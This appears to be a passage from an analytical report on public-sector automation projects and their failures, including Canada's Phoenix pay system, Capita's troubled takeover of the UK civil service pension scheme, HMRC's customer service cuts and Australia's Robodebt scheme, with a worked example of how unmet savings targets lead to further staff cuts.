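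The states made this mistake at different points. Texas tested the system on a small scale but not the job cuts, and it would have lost far less if it had sent the layoff notices after the pilot. Indiana saw problems in its own pilot but still expanded the system to 47 more counties. Michigan removed the final human check, and any agency that lets software issue penalties can make the same mistake without cutting any jobs.

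Some failures were also easier to see than others. When a call centre breaks down, people complain within weeks, and Texas stopped its rollout after three months. A false fraud finding looks like a success because the agency records another case of fraud and money to recover. MiDAS ran for about two years before the agency promised to have people check its findings.

Only Indiana won large damages from its supplier in court. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019), Justice Slaughter dissented from the award because IBM had never agreed to provide the more expensive hybrid system. He would have capped those costs at $3 million instead of $125 million. He also warned that taxpayers might come to regret the award, because suppliers would either stop bidding for Indiana's work or charge more to cover the risk. If he is right, the state will lose some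 of its $78 million to higher prices on later contracts.

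## What happened when payroll and pension work was handed to new systems?

Paying salaries and pensions ought to be easier to automate than deciding who needs welfare, because written rules cover nearly every case, employers already hold most of the data, and someone can check the resulting sum. Canada and the UK both expected to save money for these reasons. Canada took the saving out of its budgets before the new system worked, while the UK included it in a supplier's price.

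### Canada's Phoenix

In 2009 Canada's federal government set out to replace a 40-year-old pay system and move the pay staff of 46 departments into one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It budgeted C$310 million for the whole programme and expected to save about C$70 million a year from 2016-17. IBM won the contract in 2011 to adapt commercial payroll software to the government's pay rules. The resulting system, Phoenix, had to pay about 290,000 people.

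The saving depended on employing fewer pay advisers, the staff who record promotions, leave and overtime and correct mistakes. Departments cut about 1,200 of these posts before Phoenix was running, and the government replaced them with roughly 460 advisers and 90 support staff at Miramichi. It also built the C$70 million saving into its budgets before Phoenix had paid anyone.

Canada's Auditor General reported in 2018 that the executives in charge of the Phoenix pay system had kept it on budget by scaling it back rather than asking for more money. IBM had estimated in 2012 that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the government had approved only C$155 million. The executives removed or postponed some pay functions, shrank the project team and shortened the timetable. The functions they left out included processing retroactive pay, which the government needs all the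 time because it often signs its pay agreements late. They also cancelled a pilot that could have shown whether the remaining functions worked.

The Canadian government launched the Phoenix pay system in two stages, in February and April 2016. By mid-2017, about 150,000 employees were waiting for pay corrections, and outstanding errors totalled more than C$500 million in underpayments and overpayments. The government had to hire more pay staff and open extra offices for them. The Auditor General called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

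Canadian press reports in 2025 put the cost of Phoenix at more than C$5 billion. That year the government chose Dayforce, a payroll software company, to supply a replacement under a ten-year contract worth about C$350 million. Together these sums equal about 75 years of the savings Phoenix was meant to produce. Some of the C$5 billion would have been spent on running payroll under any system, and the system before Phoenix did need replacing. But the move to Dayforce will cost more than the contract, because the government has to keep Phoenix running until everyone has transferred.

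### A saving written into the price

The UK's Civil Service Pension Scheme covers 1.7 million current and former civil servants from about 300 employers. In November 2023 the Cabinet Office, the department that manages the Civil Service, chose the outsourcing company Capita to run the scheme from December 2025. Capita would replace MyCSP, a company partly owned by its staff. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the administration of the Civil Service Pension Scheme* (2025) reports that Capita was to charge £239 million over seven years, which the Cabinet Office considered £83 million cheaper than MyCSP's price.

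The £83 million was the difference between two prices, so the Cabinet Office could save it without cutting any of its own posts. That made the saving more secure than Canada's, at least while Capita kept doing the work at that price. Capita had to cut its own costs, and the Cabinet Office expected it to do so through innovation and automation.

The baseline for this saving is questionable. Adding the projected £83 million saving to Capita's £239 million price implies that staying with MyCSP would have cost £322 million, or about £46 million a year. But MyCSP's contract had cost £238 million since 2016, or about £26 million a year, which is less than the £34 million a year Capita is charging. Inflation, 200,000 extra members and tougher service standards may explain much of the difference. Even so, the Cabinet Office could report the full £83 million as a saving while spending more each year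 than before.

Officials told MPs in July 2025 that the contract required Capita to automate 95% of transactions, according to a UK Parliament transcript. But Capita had no fixed milestones for innovation or automation once it took over, because it had not yet written the improvement plan the Cabinet Office expected. The Cabinet Office's earlier contract with MyCSP had also assumed that automation would cut running costs, but the National Audit Office found that this had largely not happened.

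MyCSP had also recently found the scheme hard to automate. Since 2021 it had been working on the McCloud remedy, which compensates members for pension changes that a court ruled discriminated by age. MyCSP's chief executive told the July hearing that it had automated about half the calculations and had misjudged how much it could automate. Many members had moved between departments, and some of the pay records it needed went back years or had never been digitised.

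By then officials already knew that Capita would miss the 95% target at the start. One of them gave 85% as an example of what it might reach instead. At that rate, staff would have to deal with 15,000 of every 100,000 transactions instead of 5,000. This would probably take more than three times as many hours, because the transactions that are hard to automate tend to be the complicated ones.

The same official reassured MPs that the software would still do the pension calculations and that only the automated workflow, which moves a case from one step to the next, would be late. The committee's chair replied that the workflow was the difficult part. A pension quote can be delayed for weeks until a former employer confirms a salary, because the software cannot calculate the quote without that figure.

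Eight of Capita's 12 transition milestones were due by July 2025, and it had met one of them fully on time. The Cabinet Office withheld £9.6 million and agreed to let Capita start with a simplified IT system, with the remaining features delayed until at least March 2026. The Cabinet Office believed that Capita had underestimated how complex the transition would be.

### How many staff did Capita plan to use?

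Capita's staffing plan assumed the automation would work. Published figures for the plan conflict. The Public Accounts Committee's *Administration of the Civil Service Pension Scheme* (2025), by the MPs who scrutinise government spending, gave it as 299 staff, 33 fewer than MyCSP's 332. But according to the National Audit Office, 332 was the number of people Capita expected to need in its first year, which was already 33 fewer than MyCSP's core staff in January 2025. MyCSP therefore had 365, and the figure of 299 seems to come from subtracting the 33 twice.

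Capita objected to the committee's figure as well. In Computer Weekly's *Capita rubbishes Public Accounts Committee report claims*, the company said it would employ 506 people, compared with 332 at MyCSP. Haynes (2025), in *Letter from the Head of Public Affairs and Government Relations at Capita*, also told the committee to expect more than 500. The 332 may be the same slip, or it may be the number of staff MyCSP had left by the autumn. Either way, before it took over, Capita had dropped its plan to run the scheme with fewer people.

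The staffing numbers changed again in the last weeks. Little (2025), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, expected about 360 people to transfer from MyCSP and 196 recruits to join them. In March 2026, Capita told the Public Accounts Committee that 330 had transferred and that it had hired 180 (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

| Date of figure | Staff | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 365 | MyCSP's core staff, without the team on the McCloud remedy |
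| June 2025 | 332 | Capita's original plan for its first year |
| October 2025 | 299 | The committee's version of that plan, probably a mistake |
| October 2025 | 506 | Capita's revised plan |
| November 2025 | About 556 | The Cabinet Office's forecast of transfers and recruits |
| December 2025 | 510 | Transfers and recruits at the start, as Capita later gave them |
| February 2026 | Nearly 750 | Capita's workforce after the service broke down |

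The last figure comes from the Public Accounts Committee (2026), which heard in February that Capita had expanded from 400 staff. The 400 doesn't match the 510 either, and the two may count different groups.

Capita may still have been short of trained staff, even though it started with more people than MyCSP's core team. MyCSP estimated that it took six months to train someone to handle the most demanding work. If most of the 180 recruits were new to the scheme, Capita began with about 330 people who could do that work, almost exactly the number it had planned to use with 95% of transactions automated.

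### The handover

Little had told MPs in July 2025 that the Cabinet Office would not transfer the scheme unless it was ready. In the worst case, she said, the scheme would carry on as it was. She approved the transfer on 11 November, writing that automated calculations and AI would ensure that members saw improvements over time.

She probably could not have refused. In October the Public Accounts Committee had noted that the Cabinet Office had no agreement to keep using MyCSP's digital systems. The Cabinet Office had also used up its option to extend MyCSP's contract. Little (2026), in *Administration of the Civil Service Pensions Scheme*, later wrote that the Cabinet Office knew the IT had shortcomings and had told ministers, but could not contractually keep MyCSP on. Little added that MyCSP's service was getting worse anyway.

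Capita took over on 1 December 2025 and inherited 89,000 open cases, 13,000 of them more than a year old. It expected 7,000 or 8,000 calls in the first week and received 25,000. More than 17% of the callers said they had been told to ring back once Capita was in charge. Capita was therefore handling failure demand, meaning calls caused by the previous supplier's failures.

Little (2026) told the committee in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* that the backlog had grown to 120,000 cases by late January. About 8,500 people had retired without receiving all the money they were due, and another 6,300 cases concerned members who had died, according to the Cabinet Office (2026). In February, callers with non-priority questions waited nearly two hours on average. MPs heard in March about a terminally ill solicitor who had received his pension for November and December but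 nothing since.

The government sent about 150 civil servants, led by a senior official from HM Revenue and Customs, to help clear the work, and Capita hired more people. Capita had inherited 89,000 cases at the handover. By 26 March it had closed 145,000, but 140,000 were still open. If the inherited and open cases were counted using the same definition, about 196,000 new cases had arrived in less than four months. Many were ordinary retirements and changes of address, but people who hear nothing for weeks are likely to write again, and some of those letters will have become cases.

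In February, Capita told MPs it was committed to restoring its service standards by the end of March. In March it moved the date to the end of June, saying the original date had applied only to the most urgent work. In June the Cabinet Office expected Capita to miss that deadline too, according to Computer Weekly's *Cabinet Office states Capita set to miss Civil Service Pension Scheme deadline* (2026).

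Some of the progress did not last. Capita answered calls in 101 seconds on average in the second half of March. In June the average was almost nine minutes, and one caller waited more than three hours, according to Capita's *Oral evidence session on the administration of the Civil Service Pension Scheme* (2026). MyCSP's waits had also been long towards the end, averaging 24 minutes in November 2024, but its average from 2017 to 2024 was three minutes.

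### The July admission

In July 2026 Capita's chief executive, Adolfo Hernandez, appeared before two committees of MPs. The company missed 16 of its 21 performance targets that month. Hernandez said Capita had "not been able to deploy the technology" it needed to automate the processing, according to Computer Weekly's *Capita to lose money on pension debacle*. He also said the scheme was more complex than Capita had thought, mainly because it has around 300 employers, some of which no longer exist.

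The second explanation is weak. Capita had two years to prepare, it runs more than 200 other pension schemes, and it had administered part of this one until 2014. The number of employers was public. An MP on the committee had said in March that the complexity Capita kept describing was simply how civil service pensions work.

Nobody has explained publicly which technology failed, or why. When Capita won the contract, it promised to use generative AI in its services for members, but the 95% target covered every kind of automation, much of which would have been ordinary workflow software. The models of 2026 are far better at reading old letters and forms than anything available when Capita bid, but they still can't recover a salary record that a defunct employer never passed on.

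Some of the automation did arrive, but late. Capita told the committees that it could now produce up to 5,000 retirement quotes a week in bulk, compared with about 200 by hand. It also began sending death-in-service letters automatically in June. It had paid £4.8 billion to more than 700,000 members since December without missing a payroll run. If the bulk tool works at close to its stated capacity, the plan to save labour was sensible in principle and Capita's mistake was to promise it for the first day. But Capita did not say how many quotes it had actually sent.

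Capita's numbers call for caution. In the same letter, it said that calls had fallen from a peak of about 25,000 a day to around 9,000, but it also reported 48,223 calls for the whole of June, which is less than six days' worth at the lower rate. It probably meant calls per week, since 25,000 was the figure for its first week. Civil Service World's *Pension scheme crisis* (2026) reported that the government brought in independent auditors that month to examine the scheme's systems, partly so that the two sides could agree on the data.

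### The backlog or the technology?

Capita says the backlog was the main reason the service failed. Its contract assumed 37,300 cases, but Little says the Cabinet Office instructed Capita in July 2025 to prepare for up to 100,000, and Capita accepts that it knew of that number. It inherited fewer cases than that, so the volume alone cannot have surprised it.

Chris Clements, who runs Capita's pensions business, told the Public Accounts Committee that the company had planned for a "normal but large" workload, in which no case would be more than a month old. It could then have worked through the cases in the order they arrived. Instead, according to Capita, thousands of people had been waiting for a year or more, many of them in distress, and it had to put their cases first.

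Capita could learn very little about how many staff to hire from the total number of cases, because some cases take much longer than others. It says a change of address takes 15 minutes and a complicated pension up to 15 hours. Clearing all 89,000 cases in a year would have taken 14 people if every case had been a change of address, and more than 800 if every case had taken 15 hours.

Clements said Capita had asked in writing for the age and type of the cases and received several lists, none of them quite what it had asked for. Little replied that Capita had a discovery phase in which it could ask MyCSP anything, and that it raised no concerns about the backlog when it first did this in mid-2024. But a check in mid-2024 could not have found most of the problem, because MyCSP's staff began industrial action in June 2025, which reduced its capacity and added to the final backlog.

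Still, Capita chose an optimistic assumption. It had incomplete lists and a warning of 100,000 cases, and its predecessor's failures were public knowledge. The National Audit Office had reported in June 2025 that complaints were at their highest level since at least 2016-17. At the July hearing, the committee's chair had talked about people waiting nine months for a pension valuation. Capita could have planned for old cases on the basis of this evidence.

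The two suppliers also disagree about the state of the records. Capita told MPs in February that it had received 20 million lines of corrupt data, whereas MyCSP said it knew of about a million errors. Some of the difference may come from how they counted, since one wrong field can produce an error on many lines. MyCSP's chief executive said the company had raised concerns in July 2025 about Capita's readiness. According to Computer Weekly, he also said that more dress rehearsals, and a period with both companies running the scheme in parallel, might have helped. He had an interest in defending MyCSP's own failed service, but his suggestion is a good one, because a parallel run would have shown Capita the real files before it became responsible for them.

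The backlog explains much of what went wrong in the first winter, but not why Capita had missed three of its first six milestones by March 2025, eight months before it opened an inherited case, or why it still could not deploy the technology the following July. Little says the missing IT and automation "significantly impacted" Capita's ability to deal with old and new work. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support her. With a backlog of old and difficult cases, Capita also particularly needed the software to take routine work off its experienced staff.

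The Cabinet Office shares the blame. It agreed to a saving that relied on automation, let Capita start before all of the automation was in place, and had no fallback. It had also seen service on this scheme fall in much the same way in 2014, when Capita passed its part of the work to MyCSP. That suggests some of the disruption comes from changing suppliers, whatever technology the new one uses. MyCSP's staff turnover rose from 12% to 24% in 2024, after the Cabinet Office announced that MyCSP had lost the contract. Unlike the Texas caseworkers, these staff had not been sent layoff notices, but they left for a similar reason.

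The National Audit Office is investigating the handover and Capita's performance since. Its report, *Transfer of the Civil Service Pension Scheme to Capita*, is due in winter 2026/27 and had not appeared by early December 2026. Until it is published, much of the evidence comes from organisations defending themselves.

### Who has paid

So far Capita has borne most of the measurable cost. In July it expected the contract to cost it £35 million to £50 million in cash during 2026. The contract caps its profit margin at 10%, so the most it could earn on £239 million over seven years is about £24 million, less than the cash it expected to lose in 2026 alone. The government has also deducted money every month for poor service, but has not said how much because Capita disputes the sums.

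In September a minister told Parliament that Capita had failed to meet its commitment, according to the Civil Service Pensioners' Alliance's *Ministerial Statement* (2026). On 23 November Capita warned that its 2027 profit would be £85 million to £95 million lower than it had forecast, and it plans to ask shareholders for £190 million, according to Business Quarter's *Capita plans £190m raise after contract setbacks* (2026). It also replaced Hernandez with its finance chief, Pablo Andres, according to Professional Pensions' *Capita chief executive replaced as firm expects £95m hit to profits* (2026). The profit warning was Capita's second in six months. Its shares fell by more than 70%, according to The News International's *Capita CEO exits as shares plunge 70% amid civil service pension failures* (2026).

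Capita's expected fall in profit for 2027 alone is at least as large as the £83 million the Cabinet Office hoped to save over the whole contract. Other contracts may account for part of the fall. But if most of it comes from the pension scheme, the automation has not removed the cost of the work, and the Cabinet Office is saving money only because Capita's shareholders are paying the difference.

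Taxpayers have also paid for the team of civil servants, which will cost £12.5 million in 2026-27, slightly more than one year's share of the £83 million. A minister promised to recover the money from Capita "to the penny". Capita agreed to pay for the team from May but not from February, when it started, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Pension Scheme ‘months’ away from recovery, MPs told*. Capita's own statement gives the starting date as 10 April. The £12.5 million excludes the value of the work these people would otherwise have been doing, much of it presumably at the tax authority.

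The delays have hurt members in ways that don't appear in any budget. Government employers had lent £4 million to people waiting for their pensions by mid-March, and £22.1 million to more than 3,900 people by August. The loans are interest-free and cost the government little, but one MP objected that it was lending people money it already owed them.

In July 2025 officials cited Capita's work on another pension scheme they managed as a reason to trust it with the civil service contract. The same Cabinet Office team of about 60 oversaw Capita's Royal Mail pension contract, which the government terminated in April 2026, Computer Weekly reported. By late March the government had already awarded Capita a separate contract, called Synergy, Little told MPs. *How those outside the bubble see the Capita pension crisis* (Tapper, 2026) reports that in November the Public Accounts Committee opened a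 new inquiry into what it called the "chaos" at the civil service scheme.

The Cabinet Office would find it hard to leave its contract with Capita, a problem known as lock-in. Capita and MyCSP were the only bidders, and Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister responsible, has said that going back to MyCSP was neither legal nor sustainable. He called the contract a "prime candidate" for bringing in-house. Simon Hoare, who chairs one of the two committees, pointed out that this might take two years, during which Capita would have less reason to improve. The £83 million saving builds up over the seven-year contract, so if the government took the work back after three years, it would have saved about £36 million at most, before the cost of another handover.

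## How do revisions push more work onto the system and leave fewer staff?

When automation fell short at Capita and on Canada's Phoenix, the organisations in charge added staff. But if the Treasury has already taken the saving out of a department's budget, the department may respond to a shortfall by giving the software more cases, dropping human checks or cutting more posts.

Officials first book a saving and remove the posts. The system then handles fewer cases than planned, and the remaining staff cannot keep up with the rest. A backlog grows, people ring to ask about their cases, and officials have to close a bigger gap with fewer people in the next plan. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each step can look reasonable to the official who has to balance that year's budget.

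### A worked example

Suppose 100 staff, who each cost £40,000 a year, complete 100 units of work a month. Officials buy a system for £800,000 a year and expect it to do 40% of the work, so they cut 40 posts. That would save £1.6 million a year gross and £800,000 net.

The system handles only 25% of the work. That leaves 75 units a month for 60 people, who can complete only 60 units. After a year the backlog is 180 units, or three months' work for the whole team.

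The department could hire 15 people back. It would still have cut 25 posts, but its net saving would fall from £800,000 to £200,000, and somebody would have to explain the drop. Or it could raise the automation target to 55% and cut 15 more posts. Although the service would get worse, the forecast would show 45 staff handling 45 units and a net saving of £1.4 million.

| Share of work the system really handles | Units left for 45 staff | Change in the backlog each month |
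|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | Grows by 30 |
| 40% | 60 | Grows by 15 |
| 55% | 45 | None |
| 70% | 30 | Shrinks by 15 |

If the software improves to the 40% that officials first promised, the backlog still grows as fast as it did before the revision. At 55% it stops growing, but nobody has time to work on the 180 units already waiting. Clearing those within a year would take 70%.

The higher target may be reasonable, since a department that replaces an old system with a 2026 model might well get from 25% to 55%. But it would do better to wait for the result before cutting posts. If it keeps all 60 staff until the software reaches 55%, they can then clear 15 units of backlog a month and finish in a year. Keeping the extra 15 people for that year costs £600,000.

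The example understates the problem in two ways. It ignores failure demand. If one waiting case in ten generates an extra unit of work each month, the monthly gap has doubled by the time the backlog reaches 150. It also assumes that every case takes the same effort, but software usually handles the easy ones, so a system that handles 25% of the cases may remove only 15% of the work.

Managers can also close the gap by dropping human checks. If five people review the software's decisions, moving them to casework helps immediately, but the errors they would have caught may not come to light for months. The supplier has little reason to object to its system taking on a bigger role, particularly if it can charge for the extra work through a contract variation, as IBM did in Indiana.

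### The tax authority's first round of cuts

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has been through much of this sequence twice. In 2010 it agreed to cut the running costs of its personal tax work by £193 million a year by 2014-15, largely by automating more and moving taxpayers online. According to the National Audit Office's *The quality of service for personal taxpayers* (2016), it beat that target, saving £257 million (32%) and reducing its personal tax staff from 26,000 to 15,000. Service stayed as good or improved for most of that time, and HMRC answered 79% of calls in 2013-14, up from 48% three years earlier.

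In 2013-14 HMRC introduced an automated phone system and paperless self-assessment, which it expected to reduce demand for advice. People kept calling as before, but HMRC still released 5,600 personal tax staff in 2014-15 to stay within its budget. Its board had noted in December 2013 that the coming budgets would harm customer service, but concluded that HMRC could cope by moving staff around.

Reassigning staff mostly shifted the shortage to other work. HMRC moved people from maintaining tax records to answering phones, and the number of unresolved discrepancies in those records rose from 2.4 million to 4.6 million in a year. The average wait on the main tax helpline still reached 34 minutes in October 2015. That autumn HMRC recruited 2,400 people, more than 40% of the number it had let go, and waiting times fell sharply.

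The National Audit Office valued callers' time at £17 an hour and estimated that the cost to them of calling the helpline rose from £63 million in 2012-13 to £97 million in 2015-16. Callers lost £4 for every £1 that HMRC saved on answering calls. HMRC's accounts don't include callers' losses, so the cut looked like a saving to the department even though it left the country worse off overall.

The documents for this round show that HMRC cut staff for budget reasons after its new services had failed to reduce demand. They do not show that the failure made the cut bigger, because HMRC had always planned to make most of its savings in the last two years. It then planned to cut personal tax staff by another 34% over five years, again by moving taxpayers online. This time it slowed the first year's cut to 3.5% and obtained an extra £71 million to cover the transition.

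### The second round

In the 2021 Spending Review, HMRC agreed to save £75 million a year on customer service by 2024-25. Then inflation rose, and ministers wanted more savings from every department. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) explains that HMRC protected the staff who check whether people pay the right tax, so most of the extra cuts fell on customer service, and its target doubled to £149 million. Inflation, rather than any failure of automation, caused this revision.

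The next increase did come from a shortfall. By 2023-24 HMRC had saved £53 million, £22 million less than planned, and at most £33 million of that would recur. HMRC therefore had to find £116 million of new savings in 2024-25. If it had met its 2023-24 target with lasting savings, it would have needed only about £74 million. To stay within its budget, it planned to cut frontline customer service staff by 14% in one year, after cutting them by 9% over the previous four.

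The HMRC documents link one year's shortfall to the next year's cut more directly than those in any other case, but they tie only part of the shortfall to software. HMRC had also counted on less sick leave and fewer managers, and IT outages and inflation made the shortfall worse.

HMRC's own forecast from January 2024 shows how it tried to make the numbers fit.

| | Average staff, 2024-25 |
|---|---|
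| Extra staff needed to meet its service targets, beyond what it could afford | 4,150 |
| Reduction expected from changes already planned | About 1,300 |
| Reduction expected from 26 new ideas | About 1,900 |
| Gap that remained | About 950 |

Some 800 of the 1,900 had no business case. HMRC expected about 520 to come from closing or restricting phone lines, many others from telling people about existing digital services, and few from improving those services. By April it had also raised its forecast of staff savings from programmes already under way by about 400. This resembles the move from 40% to 55% in the worked example, but the auditors do not say why HMRC raised the forecast, so any link with the shortfall is an inference.

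People used HMRC's online accounts and app 199 million times in 2022-23, up from 62 million in 2016-17. Between 2019-20 and 2022-23, HMRC's advisers answered 22% fewer calls, but each call took 21% longer, so the time they spent on calls fell by only 6%. A forecast based only on the number of calls would have overstated the saving by more than three times.

Part of the reason is probably that simple questions had moved online, leaving the hard ones for advisers. The National Audit Office gives other possible explanations, including that advisers may have become less efficient or that callers who finally got through may have saved up several questions. HMRC could not distinguish between these explanations.

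It also estimated that failure demand caused 72% of its calls in 2023-24, up from 65% in 2018-19. This broad category includes calls caused by taxpayers' own mistakes and calls from people who wanted an update before HMRC was late. Still, at least 13% of all calls came from people chasing progress, and cutting staff makes such calls more likely.

HMRC covered part of the gap by hiring temporary staff. In 2023-24 it spent an extra £36 million on about 1,000 of them, and £20 million of that came from its transformation budget, which was meant to fund the changes that would close the gap.

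### Closing the phone lines

HMRC also closed its self-assessment helpline for three months in summer 2023, with two working days' notice, and moved 350 staff to other work. In March 2024 it announced that it would close the line from April to September every year and open the VAT helpline for only five days a month. Professional bodies and others objected that its digital services could not do everything callers needed. HMRC halted the plan a day after announcing it.

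HMRC's evaluation of the 2023 trial found that people still filed their returns and paid their tax, and that more of them used the website. But HMRC had not asked taxpayers' representatives what had happened to their clients, and it could not track callers from the phone line to the website to see whether they got an answer. Charities that help vulnerable taxpayers reported large increases in calls to their own lines.

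The closures would also have made HMRC's performance look better than it was. HMRC expected its headline measure, the share of attempts to reach an adviser that succeed, to improve, because calls that people cannot make don't count as failed attempts. If 15 units of work go undone each month, a manager can clear the backlog by completing them or by persuading 15 people to give up, and the published figure may look the same either way.

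In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee said it was concerned that HMRC had "sought to degrade its telephone service" to push people online. Jim Harra, who ran HMRC, called such claims "completely baseless" and said waits had fallen by 17 minutes since the previous April, Civil Service World reported. The committee pointed out that in the first 11 months of 2023-24 the phone system had cut off 43,690 people who had waited 70 minutes, according to the BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service*.

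The auditors found that HMRC felt it had to close phone lines to catch up and to compel people to use digital services. This shows that it restricted phone access partly to change behaviour, but not that it wanted long waits on the lines it kept open. A shortage of advisers is enough to explain those waits.

The auditors blamed the order in which HMRC made changes more than its strategy. They said HMRC and its customers were caught in "a declining spiral of service pressures and cuts", and recommended that HMRC reduce staff only once it had evidence of what a digital service could save. Hours after they published, the Treasury announced £51 million for the helplines (Williams, 2024, *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines*), so the second round, like the first, ended with funding for staff to answer calls.

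### A larger target

Service did recover in 2025-26, when HMRC answered 85.1% of attempts to reach an adviser, meeting its target for the first time since 2017-18. The average wait fell from nearly 19 minutes to under 13. In its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), HMRC credits both people needing to get in touch less and extra funding for more advisers. Calls fell 13%, from 33.5 million to 29.1 million, according to *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. A fall that large suggests the digital services are now doing some of what HMRC hoped, though HMRC does not say how much of the improvement came from fewer calls and how much from more advisers.

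Meanwhile, the savings target has grown. In June 2025 the UK government published a plan for HMRC to make net efficiencies of £773 million a year by 2028-29, or 13.1% of its planned day-to-day budget. The plan also aims for people to serve themselves digitally in at least 90% of interactions by 2029-30. Five months later, HMRC had still not achieved the efficiencies it expected from digital services, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* (2025).

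The published plan does not support the view that the sequence is starting a third time, with a new target covering for the old one. Only £126 million of the planned £773 million, about a sixth, comes from moving people to digital services. More comes from replacing old IT (£235 million) and from general improvements in productivity (£274 million). HMRC also started well. It reported £137 million of gross efficiencies in 2025-26, including £63 million from IT, against a target of £134 million, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026).

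The 90% goal looks harder. Digital and automated channels handled 78% of interactions in 2025-26, up from 76.2% the year before. To reach 90% in four years, HMRC has to gain three percentage points a year. The share that people handle has to fall from 22% to 10%, and the interactions they handle will include most of the difficult ones.

HMRC is counting on newer technology and plans to introduce an AI-enabled contact centre in phases from 2026-27. According to *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services* (Ingham, 2026), it has also signed a 15-year contract with Salesforce, worth up to £2 billion, that includes AI tools for caseworkers. These tools should do much better than the chatbot HMRC launched in 2020, which fully resolved about half of the 53 sample queries the National Audit Office tried. A modern voice agent could explain how tax works on two jobs, which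 the old chatbot couldn't. It can also tell someone that their repayment is late, but the repayment won't arrive any sooner unless HMRC also speeds up processing.

### Social Security's phone agent

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, cut its staff first and expanded automation afterwards. In February 2025 it announced that it would cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000, as part of a wider drive to reduce the federal workforce. During 2025 it expanded its use of an AI agent to answer calls to its national phone line. That summer it also moved about 1,000 employees from local offices to the phones.

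The transfer suggests that the AI agent had not replaced enough human advisers. It also repeats what HMRC did in 2014, when it kept up its phone service by moving staff from work callers could not see. A local office that loses staff to the phone line will take longer to process claims, and some of the people waiting will call it.

The agency reported much shorter waits over the year, and its inspector general found in December 2025 that its published phone figures were accurate. However, the headline average counts callers who accept a callback as if they had not waited. And when a call ends with the AI agent, the agency knows that no employee had to take it, but that doesn't mean the caller got an answer.

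The staffing target came before the AI agent's wider use, so a shortfall in automation cannot have caused it. The cut may instead have made the agency keener to automate. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the dates.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went furthest in removing people from decisions. It used old data-matching software and no machine learning. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings benefit recipients had reported with tax office records, going back to 2010-11, and demanded repayment where the two seemed to conflict.

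Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The scheme's error was to divide the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging assigns them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. The software would count A$13,000 as undeclared income.

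Compliance officers used to catch this by asking employers for payslips. They investigated about 20,000 cases a year, choosing the ones most likely to involve a real overpayment. The online version of the scheme, which started in 2016, could process as many as 20,000 cases a week because the department no longer investigated them itself. It asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, often from payslips several years old, and if they did not reply it could calculate the debt from the average.

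The department saved staff time by handing the work to claimants, so the number of cases it could process no longer depended on how many officers it employed. Ministers could increase the forecast saving just by adding cases.

The Australian government first included the Robodebt scheme in its 2015-16 Budget, in a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme began as a pilot and the government expanded it in later budgets, according to the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The scheme's projected savings eventually reached about A$4.7 billion.

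| Date | Decision | Effect on the forecast or on human checks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Budget measure, beginning with a pilot | Part of a package worth A$1.7 billion |
| December 2015 | First expansion | Raised the expected savings before the online version existed |
| Mid-2016 | Online version starts | Recipients, rather than officers, have to gather the evidence |
| Later budget measures | Further expansions | Projected total reaches about A$4.7 billion |
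| November 2019 | Government stops raising debts from averaging alone | The department needs other evidence again |

The first expansion cannot have been a response to disappointing results, because it came before the online system had started. Officials seem to have extrapolated from an untested forecast. Later expansions may have been intended to cover earlier shortfalls, but this is an inference. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which investigated the conduct of people involved, examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and did not re-examine the scheme as a whole.

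The evidence that the pursuit of savings drove the scheme is much stronger. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes wrote of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. It was illegal because averaging did not comply with the law on how to assess income, and it also produced inaccurate results.

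The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. It ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. It had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

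The scheme cost A$971 million and saved only about A$406 million. In 2020 the government promised to refund about A$720 million to people who had repaid debts they did not owe. It also settled a class action for a further A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The savings forecast of A$4.7 billion had counted each debt as money owed to the state, but in many cases the state ended up owing money to the supposed debtor.

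### What decides the direction

Phoenix and Capita ended up with more staff mainly because their errors left work that someone eventually had to do. When Phoenix underpaid a civil servant, the government still owed the money to its own employee. When Capita failed to pay a pension, the case stayed open on its books.

People charged in error under Robodebt had to prove the government wrong. Many paid because they had no payslips from five years earlier or assumed the department must be right. The department counted each wrong debt that someone paid as a saving, which gave it a reason to expand the scheme. Michigan's false fraud findings had the same effect.

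HMRC lies between these two. Its mistakes create more work for it, as the 72% figure for failure demand suggests, but it can leave calls unanswered. A caller who gives up after an hour costs HMRC nothing that day. Callers spent 7 million hours waiting in 2022-23, up from 3.2 million in 2019-20. At the £17 an hour that the auditors used in 2016, the extra time is worth about £65 million a year, more than the £53 million HMRC reported saving on customer service by 2023-24.

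It also matters who complains and how quickly officials listen. Accountants and tax advisers call HMRC regularly as part of their work, and their professional bodies can get a minister's attention. They helped reverse the 2024 closure in a day. Robodebt's victims had been on benefits, were scattered across the country and often believed the error was their own. Welfare groups and lawyers objected on their behalf from 2016, but the scheme continued until a court stopped it.

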